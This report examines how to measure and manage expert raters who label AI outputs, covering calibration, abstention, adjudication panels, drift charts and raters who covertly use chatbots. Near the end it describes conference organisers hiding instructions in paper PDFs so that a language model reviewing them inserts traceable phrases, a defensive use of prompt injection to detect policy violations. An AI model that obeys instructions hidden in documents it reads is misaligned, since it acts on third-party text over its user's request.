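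The second score is informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. An expert who says that between 3% and 90% of a population has been exposed to a hazard will probably be right but tells us little. The model multiplies the two scores to set each expert's weight, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration scores vary far more than informativeness scores, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

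In one study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 test questions on subjects such as the size of the commercial fish catch. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion, and only two experts received any weight.

Such failures are common. Across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05. Colson and Cooke found that weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies when they tested both methods on the same questions they had used to set the weights. In a fairer test, which set the weights with about 80% of the questions and compared the methods on the rest, performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33.

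On these unseen questions, the performance-weighted estimates were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but they scored better overall because they were about twice as informative. Cooke has an interest in the model's success, and earlier checks by other researchers had mixed results. One found that performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objects that this check left out one question at a time, which gives more weight to the experts who did worst on the omitted question.

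In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested whether differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers within each of 49 panels 1,000 times to create artificial experts. If only luck separated the real experts, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 cases, but it did so in 20. This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better within one session, though it doesn't show that the difference lasts for months.

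These figures don't transfer directly to raters, who mostly choose labels instead of estimating quantities, but the choice of test questions matters for raters too. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on general questions, such as the population of Venice, and that scores on them don't predict performance in the expert's field. Experts' opinions of each other are a poor substitute for testing. In a review of six panels, these opinions matched experience and publication records but not performance.

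Using the weights themselves requires more caution, because in 15 of the 33 studies, one version of the model gave all the weight to a single expert. That may be sensible for estimating a fish catch, but if psychiatrists disagree about values, it would let one psychiatrist's values decide every label.

### How well does physicians' confidence match their accuracy?

In a study that Medical Xpress described in *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013), Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 physicians to diagnose two easier and two harder written cases. The physicians got about half the diagnoses right on the easier cases and only 6% on the harder ones, according to The People's Pharmacy. Their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. It should have fallen much further, although four cases are very few and a score out of 10 is not quite a probability.

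Asking physicians whether they want help may not work much better. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents wanted to consult extra resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. But they rated the cases they got wrong as more complex, so asking raters how hard an item was might reveal more than asking whether they need help.

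Giving raters more background can also make them more confident without making them much more accurate. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an experiment by Oskamp in which clinicians received information about one patient in stages. Their confidence rose substantially at each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly.

### Can feedback improve calibration?

In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) had interns diagnose 20 chest X-rays, then tested them on ten more. Some got no feedback on the first 20, some learned whether they were right, and some also got the correct diagnosis and an explanation.

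| Feedback | Accuracy on the test | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 |
| With an explanation | 68% | 6.4 |

The interns' confidence matched their accuracy better in both feedback groups, but this may be mainly because they had become better at reading X-rays. Feedback did not improve calibration on difficult cases, though the test included only two.

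*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) used harder material. Sixty-nine trainee general practitioners diagnosed 12 written cases, and about half of them saw the correct diagnosis after each one. Accuracy was only 42%, and feedback did not improve calibration. It lowered confidence in correct diagnoses from 6.5 to 5.9 on a nine-point scale, but confidence in incorrect ones only from 5.3 to 5.1, so the gap between them shrank from 1.2 points to 0.8. Feedback seems to have made the trainees more cautious in general, but no better at recognising their mistakes.

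One likely reason raters miss their own mistakes is that recognising a mistake takes much the same knowledge as avoiding it. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a dermatology study, reaches this conclusion. It also cites an older review in which warnings, rewards and clearer instructions did little to reduce overconfidence. A developer will probably gain more from measuring each rater's calibration and correcting for it than from trying to train raters to be less overconfident.

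### Letting raters abstain

The simplest way to use a rater's doubts is to offer an "I can't judge this" option. It helps only if raters tend to abstain on items they would have got wrong. Suppose a physician would get 160 of 200 labels right, and abstains on 40. If half of those 40 would have been wrong, accuracy on the remaining 160 rises from 80% to 87.5%. If the physician abstains at random, accuracy stays at about 80% and the developer has lost 40 labels. The developer can find out which is happening by asking for a provisional label with each abstention and checking those labels on gold questions.

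Physicians differ greatly in how often they abstain. In the German study by Philipp and colleagues, a quarter of the physicians abstained on less than about 7% of answers to the hardest questions, and another quarter on more than 41%. The researchers took the majority view of those who had not abstained, so the labels on the hardest questions came disproportionately from the physicians who abstained least. These may have been the most knowledgeable physicians or just the most confident. Seven of the nine AI graders abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer.

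*Double or Nothing* (2014) proposes a payment rule to encourage crowd workers to skip questions they are unsure of. In one version, a worker's bonus doubles for every gold question answered correctly and stays the same for every one skipped, but a single wrong answer reduces pay to the minimum. Answering is then worthwhile only if the worker is more than 50% sure. To set the threshold at 80%, the developer would multiply the bonus by 1/0.8, or 1.25, instead of 2.

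Under this rule, even a physician who is 95% sure of each of ten answers has a 40% chance of losing the whole bonus. Physicians who dislike that risk would skip questions they could have answered well.

### Sending doubtful items to a second expert

A developer can send a doubtful item to another expert instead of losing the label, with adjudication if the two disagree. How much this helps depends on how well the rater's doubts distinguish wrong labels from right ones. Suppose a rater gets 300 of 1,000 labels wrong and asks for help at the same rates as the internal medicine residents did. The developer would send on 617 labels, including 204 of the 300 mistakes. Picking 617 labels at random would catch about 185 mistakes, so the rater's doubts would add very little.

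A model's confidence might help choose which items to send for review. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and an AI judge decided which of two stories was more like a third, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The AI judge agreed with people 92.8% of the time when it rated its confidence 5. When it gave a 2 or 3, agreement was no better than chance, however confident the people were. The 92.8% figure comes from only 69 comparisons, and agreement doesn't prove that either side was right.

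Some AI models' stated confidence does not show when they are likely to be wrong. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model* (2026) tested Claude, Gemini and GPT models, which marked student work and reported their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model gave nearly the same number every time, and for Gemini and GPT, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. The researchers weighted the models by their measured accuracy instead. A developer should likewise check an AI judge's stated confidence against its measured accuracy before letting it decide which human ratings need review.

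### Weighting labels by confidence

When several raters label the same response, the developer can give confident votes more weight. If safe and unsafe responses are equally common and raters' errors are independent, the right weight for a vote is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that the rater is right. A vote with 90% confidence then has a weight of 2.20, slightly more than five votes with 60% confidence (0.41 each). But if the rater who says 90% is right only 70% of the time, the weight should be 0.85, or about two votes at 60%. Using stated confidence without correcting it therefore gives overconfident raters too much influence.

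Confidence can also determine how much each example counts in training. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) weighted preference labels by a small language model's confidence. With 20% of the human annotations, this produced a better model than standard training on all of them. Because the confidence came from a model, the result doesn't show that human raters' confidence would work as well. Huang and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence, since dropping the comparisons that human annotators felt least sure about modestly improved one of their models.

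Low confidence can mean that the rater lacks the knowledge to choose, or that the two responses are about equally good. A second expert can help only in the first case. Raters should therefore separately record how sure they are and how much better the preferred response is. Giving uncertain items little weight also makes the model learn mostly from easy cases, although it may most need guidance on borderline replies to suicidal users.

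### When raters game the scale

The Brier score rewards honesty only if raters want the best expected score. If a bonus goes only to the top three raters, someone in the middle may do better by claiming 100% confidence on everything and hoping for luck. Paying each rater based only on their own score avoids this.

The confidence raters report, and how often they abstain, will also depend on what happens when they express doubt. If any confidence below 80% triggers a request for a written explanation, a busy physician will soon start reporting 85% to avoid it. If abstaining takes five seconds and pays as much as a careful label, some raters will abstain on anything long. Developers can remove much of the incentive to overstate confidence or abstain needlessly by paying the same for an abstention as for a label only if it includes a provisional label and a short reason, and by also asking for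 reasons on some confident labels.

A rater can also protect a good score by skipping every hard gold question. The developer can prevent this by scoring each abstention as 0.25, the same as an answer given with 50% confidence. An honest answer given with confidence p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so it is never expected to score worse than abstaining.

Even when raters abstain honestly, the most dangerous questions can end up with too few labels. If most physicians abstain on questions about drugs in pregnancy, the developer should recruit an obstetrician instead of relying on the few who answered. The developer should also send a random share of the most confident labels to a second expert, because a physician who is confidently wrong won't ask for help.

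## How should panels settle disagreements? Evidence from clinical trials and peer review

When a second expert disagrees with the first, the developer needs a way to choose the final label. Clinical trials have had this problem for decades, because doctors often disagree about whether a patient has had a heart attack or a stroke. Conferences and research funders have it too, and some have tested their process by having two panels judge the same work. The evidence supports independent first votes, but it supports discussion less than panelists might expect.

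### How trials settle a disputed event

In many large drug trials, when a local doctor records that a patient has had a heart attack, a committee of specialists reviews the case before it counts in the results. *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?* (Held, 2018) describes the usual procedure. A written charter names the committee and sets its rules. The trial defines each event in advance, which matters for events such as bleeding that have several definitions in use. An office collects the hospital notes, heart tracings and laboratory results, and checks that the file is complete. Two specialists then review it independently, without knowing which treatment the patient received. If they disagree, they either agree on an answer between themselves or pass the case to a meeting of senior specialists.

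Held notes that there is little evidence on how best to run this process, and trials settle disagreements in different ways. In *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, two reviewers discuss the case, and the committee's chair decides if they can't agree. In *Rationale and design of ‘discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults’*, which describes a trial of stopping statins, one reviewer explains their verdict to the other in writing. If they still disagree, a third reviewer decides without seeing the earlier verdicts. This prevents a forceful colleague from swaying the third reviewer, but it also withholds an explanation that might have been right.

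The number of reviewers can also depend on how doubtful the case is. *The effect of SENATOR*, the plan for a trial on harmful drug reactions in older patients, requires only one blinded reviewer if the hospital's investigator was sure of the verdict and the reviewer agrees. Doubtful cases go straight to two reviewers, and a case can have up to five. Nobody reviews a case from their own hospital.

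### Does adjudication change the result?

*Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, Cochrane, 2016) combined 47 trials with 275,078 patients. It compared treatment effects by dividing the odds ratio based on local verdicts by the odds ratio based on the committee's. A result below 1 means the local verdicts made the treatment look better. The average was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.04, so on average the committees made no difference to the estimated treatment effect.

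| Local assessors | Events the committee reviewed | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the treatment | Various | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Knew the treatment | Identified independently of the local assessors | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Knew the treatment | Identified by the local assessors | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

The three groups differed by more than chance would easily explain (P = 0.03), although the middle row has only two trials and every interval includes 1. The reviewers concluded that committees may be most useful when local assessors know which treatment a patient received and are likely to misclassify events.

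Later evidence also casts doubt on routine adjudication. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*, an analysis of a stroke-prevention trial, cites a pooled study of ten cardiovascular trials in which adjudication committees brought no improvement. *Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative data* found that combining questionnaires with administrative records gave treatment effects similar to those based on an expert panel's verdicts.

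A committee can correct many verdicts and still barely change a trial's conclusion. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, give a formula for trials in which assessors make the same rate of mistakes in both treatment groups:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

If the treatment lowers the event rate by 20 percentage points and both error rates are 5%, the trial will measure a drop of 18 points on average. If both error rates are 15%, it will measure 14. The errors shrink the measured effect but don't reverse it, and if the treatment does nothing, the average result is still zero.

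Comparing two AI models is similar. If raters don't know which model wrote each response, their random mistakes affect both models, and adjudicating every dispute is unlikely to change which one wins. Adjudication is more valuable for safety labels and the reference answers to gold questions, because each one has to be right. It also makes sense when raters know which model they are judging or gain from a favourable verdict, as long as the adjudicators do neither.

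### Cases the panel never sees

To save money, some trials send the committee only the events that local doctors suspect. Kahan and colleagues point out a contradiction in this, since it trusts local doctors to rule events out but not to confirm them. If the two stages make independent mistakes, the overall rates are

false positives = (local rate) × (committee rate)

false negatives = local rate + committee rate − (local rate) × (committee rate)

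Suppose a physician checks 1,000 chatbot replies, of which 50 are unsafe, and a panel reviews only the ones the physician flags. The physician misses 20% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, while the panel misjudges 5% of each kind. The panel corrects about 90 of the physician's 95 false alarms. But it never sees the ten unsafe replies that the physician passed, and it wrongly clears two of the other 40. Together, the physician and panel miss 24% of the unsafe replies, compared with 20% for the physician alone.

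Kahan and colleagues recommend that local assessors refer everything they can't definitely rule out. A developer can do the same by asking the physician to refer any reply that might be unsafe. A panel that reviews only disputes between two raters would similarly miss errors that both raters made, so it should also review a random sample of agreed labels.

### Can AI do the first review?

AI can already match committees closely on some questions. A model trained on half of a trial's cases agreed with the committee 93% of the time about whether heart failure had caused a hospital stay (Cunningham, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure*). The committee's own reviewers agreed with each other 94% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

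A model can also refer its low-confidence cases to people. *Natural Language Processing to Adjudicate Heart Failure Hospitalizations in Global Clinical Trials*, by Marti-Castellote, Reeder and colleagues, reports 83% agreement between a model and a committee. Human review of the 16% of cases where the model's confidence was lowest would have raised this to 91%. Assuming the reviewers would have matched the committee, about half of the model's verdicts on those cases were wrong, compared with about one in nine of the rest. The model's uncertainty was therefore much more informative than the internal medicine residents' requests for help. The drug's estimated effect was nearly the same whether calculated from the model's verdicts (a hazard ratio of 0.76) or the committee's (0.77).

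Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication*, adapted a system to a new trial with just 20 examples of each kind of event. The system alone recognised 86.4% of the events that human adjudicators had confirmed. This rose to 95.6% when people judged the least certain 30% of cases. The trial's result also stayed the same, but this is a weak test of the system because the treatments had performed about equally well, and random mistakes would not have created a difference between them.

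The saving depends on the question. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025), the system was confident about 81% of possible strokes but only 46% of possible heart attacks. Today's models are stronger than the ones in these studies and would probably do better.

Some mistakes come from the evidence the model receives. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model classify transcripts of calls with patients. Sometimes speech recognition mistook another word for the Chinese for "dead", and the model recorded a death. The model also counted operations from before the trial. A person who reviews an AI verdict therefore needs the original record, not just the model's summary. In AI feedback,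 the model settling the dispute may also have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the response.

### Majority vote or discussion?

Krause and colleagues at Google compared these methods in a 2018 study of diabetic eye disease. They had general ophthalmologists grade photographs of the retina separately and took the majority grade. Three retinal specialists also graded the photographs, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which served as the reference.

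The ophthalmologists' majority vote caught only 83.8% of cases of moderate or worse disease when measured against that consensus, though it correctly cleared 98.1% of the rest. The majority and the consensus differed on 193 images. In 36% of these, the majority missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Another 20% involved artefacts in the photograph, and 16% involved misclassified bleeding.

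These are mostly mistakes that one grader can point out to another. Suppose each of three physicians independently has a 40% chance of noticing a wrong dose buried in a long reply. At least two will notice it only 35% of the time, so a majority vote will usually pass the reply. At least one will notice it 78% of the time. If that physician can show the others the error, discussion could catch more than twice as many of these mistakes as a vote.

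The study doesn't show how much of the difference came from discussion, because the two groups also had different expertise. The specialists set the reference themselves, so any mistake they shared would have counted as correct. Even so, the individual specialists' first grades had kappas of 0.82 to 0.91 with the consensus, a range that overlaps the ophthalmologists' 0.80 to 0.84. So expertise alone may not explain the gap.

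Krause and colleagues then used a small set of adjudicated images to tune an algorithm, and also gave it sharper photographs. Its chance of ranking a random case of moderate or worse disease above a random milder one rose from 93.4% to 98.6%. Because they made both changes together, the gain can't be attributed to adjudication alone. Still, the result supports adjudicating a small, important set well instead of trying to adjudicate all the training data.

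### When two panels judge the same work

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, split their reviewers into two committees and had both judge 166 of the submitted papers. The committees worked independently, but reviewers within each could discuss the papers before a decision. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they split on 43. They agreed on 74% of the papers, but because most papers are rejected, chance alone would have produced 61% agreement, so kappa was only 0.33. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

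The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and again about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if different people had reviewed the submissions. The results were similar even though the field had grown a lot and the organisers had changed many details of reviewing.

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the pattern resembles the HealthBench physicians' tendency to agree on clear cases and disagree on borderline ones.

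Grant reviewers may agree even less. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with several people scoring each one. Their scores before discussion showed essentially no agreement. Reviewers also disagreed about how many weaknesses justified a given score. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, some after revision, so they were probably similar in quality, which lowers agreement statistics. The study shows that reviewers could not reliably rank good applications, but they might still have recognised a terrible one.

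### What discussion does to agreement

In an earlier paper from the same project (2017), Pier and colleagues compared scores before and after the panels met. Discussion made reviewers in the same panel agree more, but different panels agreed less with each other.

This can happen whenever members follow whoever argues best. Suppose two three-member panels score the same application, and each starts with scores of 2, 3 and 4, so both average 3. The member who gave a 2 persuades the rest of the first panel, and the member who gave a 4 persuades the rest of the second. Each panel is now unanimous, but their scores are two points apart.

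Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) tested whether discussion makes a panel's verdict more reproducible. They randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 Finnish grant proposals. Agreement between the panels had a kappa of 0.23 after discussion, the same as when the reviewers' original scores were averaged. The intervals around both figures were wide, so discussion may have helped or hurt somewhat, but the study found no sign that a discussion improves agreement enough to justify holding one.

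The retinal study seems to support the opposite conclusion, probably because a grader can point to a microaneurysm, while a reviewer who finds a proposal "unambitious" can only try to persuade the panel. Kahan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from simulations, in which discussion was worthwhile if it reduced mistakes but could do harm if it mainly made assessors think alike. For AI feedback, discussion is much better suited to disagreements about whether a drug dose is correct than to disagreements about how warm a response is.

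A panel's agreement after discussion is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is reliable. A developer can measure reliability by giving some disputes to a second panel that doesn't know the first panel's verdicts. If the panels agree on 40 of 50 disputes, the true rate of agreement could be from about 66% to 90%, but even that estimate is more informative than a report that the first panel reached consensus on every dispute.

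### How AI benchmarks settle disputes

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks based on clinicians' conversations with AI, used three or more physicians over three phases. Repeated review lets later physicians correct earlier ones. But there may be fewer independent opinions than physicians, because someone who edits a colleague's work starts from the colleague's view.

The physicians also need to know which messages the model received. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) tests a medical AI system on this benchmark. In that test, 115 of the 525 tasks included a follow-up message, such as a request to put the previous answer in a table. One common way of running the test gives the model only the last message. Supplying the whole conversation raised the system's score from 0.610 to 0.660. A panel that read the whole conversation without knowing that the model had received only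 the last message would have blamed it for ignoring the earlier ones.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a cheaper procedure in *LiveClin*. An AI system wrote examination questions from published case reports, and one physician checked each set of questions. A second, usually more senior, physician then inspected the first physician's answers. If they disagreed, the first physician revised the work until they reached consensus. The physicians disagreed on a reported 8.7% of cases, which Wang, Guo and colleagues interpret as high agreement.

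Inspection is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it can overstate agreement because the second physician has seen the first one's answer. Suppose two physicians are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions, independently. If they work separately, they will agree on 82% of the questions. If the second accepts the first one's answer without thought half the time, and otherwise judges independently, they will agree on 91%. The higher agreement makes the procedure look more reliable, but the share of questions on which both are wrong rises from 1% to 5.5%.

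Two other features of LiveClin probably raised agreement between its reviewers. The published counts cover only the 1,407 cases in the final benchmark and exclude those that physicians rejected. An AI system had also removed many flawed questions beforehand, and almost all of the remaining sets passed, so even a cursory reviewer would usually have agreed with a careful one.

Independent review can produce much lower agreement. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians marked AI answers to questions about patient records without knowing which model had written them or how an automated judge had marked them. Their kappa was 0.566. If correct and incorrect answers were equally common and the physicians' mistakes were independent, each physician would have been wrong about 12% of the time, and their majority vote about 4%. A panel with a modest kappa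 can still produce fairly accurate final labels.

But blind review doesn't always reveal much disagreement. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, three senior cardiologists independently applied a European guideline to sort 30 fictional patients into risk categories, and initially disagreed on only three. The contrast with LiveClin is therefore in how to interpret the figures, because a low disagreement rate is convincing only if the first votes were independent.

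### Matching the method to the dispute

A majority vote is the simplest way to correct raters' occasional mistakes, but it works less well when raters tend to make the same ones. Kahan and colleagues simulated trials in which each assessor was wrong 20% of the time. Going from one assessor to three raised a trial's chance of detecting a real effect from 40.1% to 55.9% when the assessors' verdicts had a correlation of 0.1, but only from 39.6% to 39.7% when the correlation was 0.9. The researchers found little benefit in using more than three assessors in most settings.

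A senior tie-breaker makes consistent decisions, which is useful when raters apply different thresholds to the same risk. But using one also gives one person a lot of influence. If raters disagree as often as the HealthBench physicians did, a single tie-breaker will decide more than a fifth of the labels. Rotating the role among several people limits that influence, as long as they all apply the same written threshold.

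The table matches these methods to the causes of disagreement.

| Cause | How to settle the dispute | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Get a third independent rating and take the majority | Two raters overlook the same error |
| One rater has evidence the others missed | Exchange written reasons, discuss them, then vote again in private | A confident rater persuades the others of a mistake |
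| Missing information about the user | Add the facts if the model had them, otherwise record a split verdict | Raters penalise the model for facts it never had |
| Unclear instructions | Have the rubric's owner decide, then rewrite the rubric | Earlier labels follow the old meaning |
| Different thresholds | Use a senior tie-breaker with a written threshold | One person's leaning decides every close case |
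| Different values | Record the split verdict and refer the question to whoever sets policy | Nobody makes the decision |

The developer often won't know the cause of a disagreement at first, so raters should write a short reason with every disputed label. Suppose two physicians disagree about a reply that recommends a painkiller. If one writes "the maximum dose is wrong", the panel can look up the dose. If the reason is "the user may have kidney disease", the panel should check whether the user mentioned it. If both physicians agree on the facts but one thinks every such reply should urge the user to see a doctor, more discussion is unlikely to help, and the developer needs a policy on when replies should say that.

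The developer still needs a way to use a split verdict. It can keep the verdict out of gold questions and out of training until there is a policy. In a release decision, a split verdict should count as a warning if one physician has identified a serious danger, even if the other two are unconvinced.

### A charter for AI feedback

A developer can adapt the trial committee's charter to AI feedback. It should be written before the first dispute, so that nobody can choose the rule that gives a convenient answer, and should cover these points:

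- **Scope.** The charter names the task, the rubric version and the use of the final labels. It defines each label and gives borderline examples.
- **Members.** It states the expertise that each kind of dispute requires, who appoints and pays the panel, and which conflicts of interest disqualify someone. Nobody settles a dispute about their own rating.
- **Case file.** Members see the full conversation as the model received it, the response, the rubric and any relevant guideline or law. They don't see the model's name or an automated verdict.
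- **First votes.** Each member votes alone and cites the passage or rule behind the vote. The system locks these votes before anyone sees a colleague's.
- **Referral.** The panel receives every dispute, everything a rater thinks might be dangerous, and a random sample of labels on which raters agreed.
- **Settlement.** The charter says which disputes go to a third vote, a discussion or a tie-breaker, and when the panel should stop and record a split.
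- **Records.** The developer keeps the first votes, the reasons, any changes and the final verdict. It reports agreement from the first votes, and gives some disputes to a second panel.
- **Revision.** If the same dispute keeps returning, the rubric's owner must clarify the rule and have raters recheck the labels it affects.

The order of these steps affects how much physician time they take. If two physicians rate 1,000 responses and disagree on 220, giving each dispute a third rating, at three minutes per rating, takes 11 physician-hours. Discussing every dispute for ten minutes with three physicians takes 110. Panels can therefore save time by settling obvious slips with a third vote and discussing only disputes in which someone has cited evidence that the others can check. For the most dangerous errors, the panel should look at that evidence even when the rater who cited it is outvoted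 two to one.

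## How should raters be monitored after they qualify?

A panel can correct only the labels that reach it. A rater who passed a demanding test may become careless within a few months, or may start handing the work to a chatbot. Carelessness and chatbot use leave different signs, so a developer needs separate checks for each.

### Drift and fatigue

Raters seldom notice when their judgments drift. A physician who has read hundreds of bad replies may start to accept mediocre ones, or may forget one of the rubric's rules. Fatigue sets in faster, and a developer can check for it by randomizing the order of items and comparing a rater's first and last hours of work.

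The most direct test for drift is to show raters an item again some weeks later, without telling them they have already rated it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, used 80 hidden repeats for each of two annotators. One gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it. Drift would push most of the changes in one direction, so this looks like ordinary wavering over close cases.

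The second annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. Two changes are too few to show a shift, since even five in one direction and none in the other could plausibly be chance. But the same annotator called 5.6% of the 2026 items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. A developer should therefore repeat items and also track how often each rater uses each label, especially rare labels.

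The items came in random order, so a shift like this affects every group of items about equally. If raters compare two models in random order, drift will have little effect on the ranking. It can have a much larger effect on whether a model passes a release rule such as "no more than 2% of replies may be unsafe".

Having several raters judge the same items shows whether one rater has started to disagree with the others. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) calculated each annotator's average kappa with colleagues who had judged at least 50 of the same items, and required at least five such colleagues. Some annotators had too little overlap to get a score, so this method could not screen them.

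In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, one of the four raters gave models an average of 2.47 for recognising the delusion, while the others averaged 2.09 to 2.21. The researchers used the median score, which limits the effect of one unusual rater. The raters disagreed more about a yes/no label for referrals. In the first round, one rater applied it to 6% of items and another to 38%, and alpha was only 0.171. The researchers describe this as construct drift, meaning that the raters were no longer using the label for the same thing. The label itself needs a clearer definition, so retraining one rater would not fix the problem.

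If all the raters become more lenient together, they will still agree with one another. Repeated items and gold questions can reveal the shift because the old labels and reference answers stay the same.

### A control chart for one rater

A control chart tracks results over time and raises an alarm when they leave their expected range. One common type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up small deviations that would look harmless in any single week. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the formula for detecting an increase:

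new total = max(0, old total + x − μ − k)

Here x is this week's result, μ is the expected result, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary bad luck from building up. Suppose a physician answers ten gold questions a week and normally gets 95% right, so that μ is 0.5 mistakes. If k is also 0.5, the chart adds each week's mistakes and subtracts one, but never goes below zero. In this example, the physician's accuracy drops to 80% at the start of week 5:

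| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the alarm level is 1, the chart raises a false alarm in week 3. If the level is 3, it raises none, but the developer doesn't learn of the problem until week 7. The next table gives the long-run averages, assuming that the physician also labels 190 ordinary replies a week.

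| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a drop to 80% | Wrong labels by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 61 |
| 2 | 53 weeks | 2.4 weeks | 93 |
| 3 | 225 weeks | 3.4 weeks | 130 |
| 4 | 913 weeks | 4.4 weeks | 168 |

Level 1 is the same as requiring raters to get nine of ten right every week. With 50 raters, it would produce about four false alarms a week, and managers would probably start to ignore them. Level 3 would produce about one a month, but it would be much slower to detect a small decline, taking about 16 weeks on average for a drop from 95% to 90%.

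Hospitals face the same trade-off. Gomon (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, tested charts on Dutch joint-replacement records and noted that existing methods for such data usually require guessing in advance how much worse the results will get, which Gomon's version avoids. A developer using simpler charts can run two, one tuned for sudden drops and one for slow declines.

The same method works for tracking how often a rater changes their label on repeated items, or how often they flag replies. If every rater's chart moves in the same week, the likely cause is a new model, a revised rubric or a faulty gold question.

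### When a chatbot does the rating

The early study *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers hired to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. The estimate was based on keystroke records and a text classifier. Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, so the figure may not apply to rating.

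Later estimates depend heavily on the task and the method. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) looked for survey participants who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, or who pasted something into every open-ended answer. These signs flagged 8% of participants in a five-minute survey on Prolific, but they miss people who use a chatbot built into the browser and can wrongly flag people who draft their answers elsewhere.

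The best recent evidence on experts comes from peer review. For the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), some reviewers were completely banned from using language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey taken afterwards, in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using one. The survey excluded reviewers the organisers had already caught. Respondents who admitted questionable use often blamed their workload, a lack of time or unclear rules.

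*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers also hid instructions in each paper's PDF. These told a language model to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. A review containing both phrases was strong evidence of a violation, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. The check flagged 795 reviews, about 1.5% of those under the ban, from 506 people. It could detect only reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and copied enough of the output, so the true rate was probably much higher.

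The reviewers were not paid raters, and many used chatbots to polish text or understand a paper, which is less serious than letting a chatbot choose the verdict. The ban had almost no effect on the scores papers received, but this is only weak evidence that chatbot use is harmless, because many reviewers in both groups used chatbots.

Public evidence of paid raters using AI to do their work comes mostly from company and worker reports. A Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs, according to Futurism. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, one of whom said people lose their jobs for using AI this way "all the time". These reports don't establish how common the practice is, and nobody seems to have published a reliable rate for expert raters.

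Substituting a chatbot's judgement for the rater's own matters even though some chatbots may now rate more accurately than a tired physician, because the developer is paying for a judgement independent of AI. If the chatbot has the same blind spot as the model under test, the rater will approve the errors the developer hired an expert to find. The developer could also run the chatbot itself for far less money, and would then know which labels came from it.

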